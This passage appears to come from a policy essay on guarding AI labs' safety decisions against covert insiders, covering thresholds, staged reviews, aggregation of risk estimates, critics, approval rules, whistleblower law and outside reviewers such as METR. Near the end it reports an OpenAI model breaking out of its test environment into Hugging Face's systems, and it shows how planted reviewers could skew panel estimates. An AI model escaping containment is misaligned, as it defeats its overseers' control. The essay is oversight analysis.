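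But evidence often leaves room for dispute. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, examined the danger that Anthropic's models might automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So even with a written threshold, informed people could doubt whether the models had crossed it. An agent of influence who designed or interpreted the tests could exploit such doubts without changing the threshold.

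A lab can also rewrite the threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that unilateral commitment. Nathan Calvin of Encode later listed the change among complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that the company had needed the flexibility.

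Nothing suggests that a hidden sponsor was involved. Anthropic published the new text, and critics attacked it openly. The episode shows that a lab's leaders can withdraw a written limit if they think it has become too burdensome. OpenAI has revised its rules too. In August it called its original Preparedness Framework, which it had largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, eWeek reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

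A sponsor might gain more from one such revision than from winning an argument about a single model, because the new rule would also apply to every later model. State law does little to prevent this. California and New York require frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. California does require large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

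A lab could go further and apply a looser threshold only to models it has not begun to test, so that nobody could use the change to get a particular model released. This has the drawback Amodei had in mind. A threshold from 2023 may be badly wrong about a model from 2026, and the lab would have to keep using it for a while.

### Recorded reasons and staged reviews

OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings surprises and AI is hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear power.

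Even an incomplete safety case can help, because it breaks a conclusion into claims that people can challenge one at a time. In its August report, Anthropic supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A colleague who doubts this claim can ask for the evidence for it without accusing anybody of bad judgement overall. OpenAI's September pause shows the same advantage, because once a model reached the live internet, staff knew which part of the safety case had failed.

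Written reasons would mainly make it harder to brief executives selectively or quietly weaken a test. For example, whoever inherited the hypothetical hacking test that stops after an hour could read the designer's explanation for the limit and disagree with it.

However, a false reason can look as convincing in a written record as a true one. Records also take time to write, and courts can order companies to hand them over. Employees who expect a lawyer to read their notes may discuss their frank views in person instead of writing them down.

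In November, OpenAI described different safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, it confines the model to a closed environment. When staff begin using the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. On release, the company adds protection against misuse. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

Someone who hid a weakness from the first reviewers would therefore also need the later reviewers to miss it. The later reviewers would also have new evidence, since labs typically use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Staff had access to an early version of Anthropic's Mythos for at least six weeks before the company announced it. But the second and third reviews add little if those groups only read the first group's summary.

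### Combining private estimates

Private written estimates, like secret first votes, prevent cascades in a panel. The lab then has to combine the estimates, and its choice of method affects the result more than one might expect.

Suppose nine reviewers estimate the chance that releasing a model will cause serious harm, and the lab permits a release only if the combined figure is below 4.5%. Their honest estimates are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10%. The mean and the median (the fifth estimate in order of size) are both 6%, so the lab holds the model back whichever it uses.

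Now suppose a sponsor replaces the two most worried reviewers with agents who both answer zero.

| Panel | Estimates (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest reviewers | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 6.0% | 6% |
| Two agents replace the highest two | 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 4.0% | 5% |
| Three agents replace the highest three | 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3.2% | 4% |

With two agents, the mean falls below the limit, so a lab that uses the mean releases the model. The median also falls but stays above 4.5%, so a lab that uses the median still holds the model back. Discarding the highest and lowest estimates before taking the mean would not have prevented the release, because the remaining seven average 4.1%.

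A third agent defeats the median too. The median gives protection only while there are few agents and the honest estimates are not close to the limit. If the limit had been 5.5%, two agents would have been enough to defeat the median.

The median offers more protection against a sponsor who wants delay, because a risk estimate can't go below zero but can go as high as 100%. Nine honest reviewers might all estimate the risk at 3%. If an agent replaced one of them and answered 100%, the mean would rise to nearly 14% while the median stayed at 3%.

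But the median also ignores an honest reviewer who has found something the others missed. If the person who said 10% had instead discovered a serious flaw and said 60%, the median would still be 6%. A lab should therefore ask anyone far from the median to explain their estimate, then let everybody revise privately. The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, works roughly like this. The second round gives a persuasive agent a chance to sway the other reviewers, but the first estimates stay on record, so the lab can see who changed theirs and ask what convinced them.

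None of this helps if all nine reviewers rely on the same misleading test, or if the sponsor's agent chooses the panel. The example is also simpler than real decisions, since reviewers may disagree about what counts as serious harm, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't decide on releases by a numerical rule. Even so, a lab could collect private estimates with little effort and give them to the people who decide.

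### Critics whose job is to object

In October 2025, Anthropic gave critics a formal part in a risk assessment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of the argument, which Anthropic published along with a separate review by METR.

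Colleagues have no reason to question the loyalty of someone whose job is to object. An assigned critic can also draw out doubts that other employees have partly given up. A quiet employee whom a campaign has made slightly less confident may not speak up at the meeting, but she might share her concerns if the critic asks about them beforehand.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported in 2001 that people came up with better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter than someone playing devil's advocate. So it would make sense to pick critics who already have doubts.

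A covert agent would find the critic's job attractive because it comes with permission to look for problems and cause delays. Rotating the job would limit how long any one person had that permission, but critics would have less experience. Anthropic also had its Claude model review the August risk assessment. A model can't take a bribe, but whoever writes its instructions can influence what it looks for.

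### How many people should have to approve

Requiring several people to approve a release makes it harder for one agent to push a dangerous model through, but it also helps an agent who wants to delay one. To estimate both effects, suppose that honest approvers judge independently, and that each catches a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time.

| Chance that the model gets through | All three must approve | Two of three must approve |
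|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, three honest approvers | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Dangerous model, one agent who always approves | 9% | 51% |
| Safe model, three honest approvers | 72.9% | 97.2% |
| Safe model, one agent who always objects | 0% | 81% |

If all three approvers must agree, an agent who wants a premature release gains fairly little, but one who wants delay can block any release. A two-of-three rule copes well with an obstructive agent but lets a dangerous model through about half the time when one approver is dishonest. A lab has to decide which mistake would be worse, and the answer may differ between releasing a chatbot and publishing model weights, which nobody can take back.

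A compromise is to let any one approver stop a release for a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, and to extend the halt only if the objector can name a test that would settle the question, as honest objectors usually can. An agent could still delay a release by two weeks, and some real dangers are hard to test for, so the people making the final decision would need to consider serious but vague worries.

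An organisation chart can show more layers of review than an influence operation would have to get past. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, only makes recommendations, so someone who had won over the leadership would not need its consent. If the leadership rejected a recommendation, the board could at least ask why.

### Interests and outside contacts

Most of the evidence against an agent of influence concerns the link to a sponsor, so a lab could ask about such links. Everyone who takes part in a safety decision could declare whether any party with a stake in it, including investors and rival labs, has paid them, funded their research or discussed a job with them. Colleagues could then weigh the advice of anyone who declares a link as they would a lobbyist's.

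Someone under pressure can answer routine questions more easily than questions in a special interview. A researcher whose parents have received a strange call could mention it on a form that everybody fills in, including the chief executive. The questions should cover payments and requests rather than nationality or relatives, or the form will become another way to cast suspicion on foreign-born staff.

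If prosecutors have described Alfozan's messages accurately, a rule requiring staff to declare their interests would have forced him to disclose the Saudi job talks or hide them. That is a fairly small gain. AI researchers constantly receive offers, and few would want to tell their employer, so most declarations would be incomplete for innocent reasons. A deliberate agent would lie, and an unwitting one might not think of a friend as an interest to declare.

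Labs have begun to set conflict-of-interest rules for outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would examine its work from inside the company, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on their conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Employees who write a lab's evaluations and summaries could do at least as much damage as outsiders, so it would be reasonable to apply the same rules to them.

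### Staff concerns and the law

Colleagues are often best placed to notice that a test has changed for no good reason or that an executive has stopped asking about a danger. They need a way to report it without going through the manager who made the change.

AI companies have sometimes made it risky for staff to speak out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It also describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which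 account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees who see such a case will hesitate to speak.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has barred developers from punishing some employees for telling the authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

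The protection is narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

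An evaluator who thought someone was weakening her team's tests might therefore be protected if she could connect the tests to a danger on that scale. An engineer from another team who overheard the same conversation probably would not be. California's general whistleblower law would still cover him if he reasonably believed he was reporting something illegal, but giving bad advice about a safeguard is not a crime.

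The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, and since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that the harm had other reasons. But she must be reporting a breach of the law, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use European protection against an American employer.

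The strongest proposal in the US Congress is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offered nearly the same protections and also covered contractors. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

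They gave an example of why the difference matters. An OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

Congress could also take away whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a similar override in September but had published no text. It was therefore impossible to tell whether California's whistleblower rules would survive.

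Anonymous channels protect impostors as well as honest staff. Zoom's managers received fabricated complaints, and a sponsor could send a lab similar ones about a rival's favourite researcher or a model it wanted to delay. The lab can limit the harm by treating an anonymous message as a reason to check something, never as a vote. An unsigned claim about what most of the safety team thinks deserves very little weight because nobody can check it.

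Checking reports takes time, so someone who wanted to cause delay could send one plausible false report after another. A channel that uses coded identities would help by letting the lab see that the same person had been wrong four times, without revealing who it was.

### What outside reviewers can see

Reviewers from another organisation don't depend on the lab's managers for promotion and may not share the habits that a hidden sponsor has encouraged there. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public test so far of how well external review works.

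For the 2025 pilot report, METR saw unredacted drafts, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR published one review of the report as received and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

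*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) deals with the risk that models might act against their developer's intentions. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

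A reviewer who could see only the public report would have missed that last point. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal report alone and described their review as "relatively lightweight". If someone at Anthropic had kept a worrying result out of that report, the reviewers would have had no way to find it. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts.

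METR's access has improved since then. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Reviewers who can inspect the systems themselves would be much harder for someone inside the lab to mislead.

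The public still sees only part of what independent assessors find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to redact, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

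A sponsor could also target reviewers such as METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The paper also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published criticism of Anthropic. But a recruiter would try to exploit friendships between reviewers and lab staff, and could influence either group through the other.

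The small number of reviewers makes infiltrating one more serious. METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It is also one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. An agent at METR might influence what several labs believe about their models, while an agent inside one lab could usually reach only that lab. Having four assessors should help if at least two examine the same question separately, but not if each looks at something different. Every extra reviewer is also another person who could leak a lab's secrets.

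A legal duty to admit outside reviewers would stop a lab from ending the reviews when they became inconvenient. The Senate draft in September would have let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in court. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the three negotiators, insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests.
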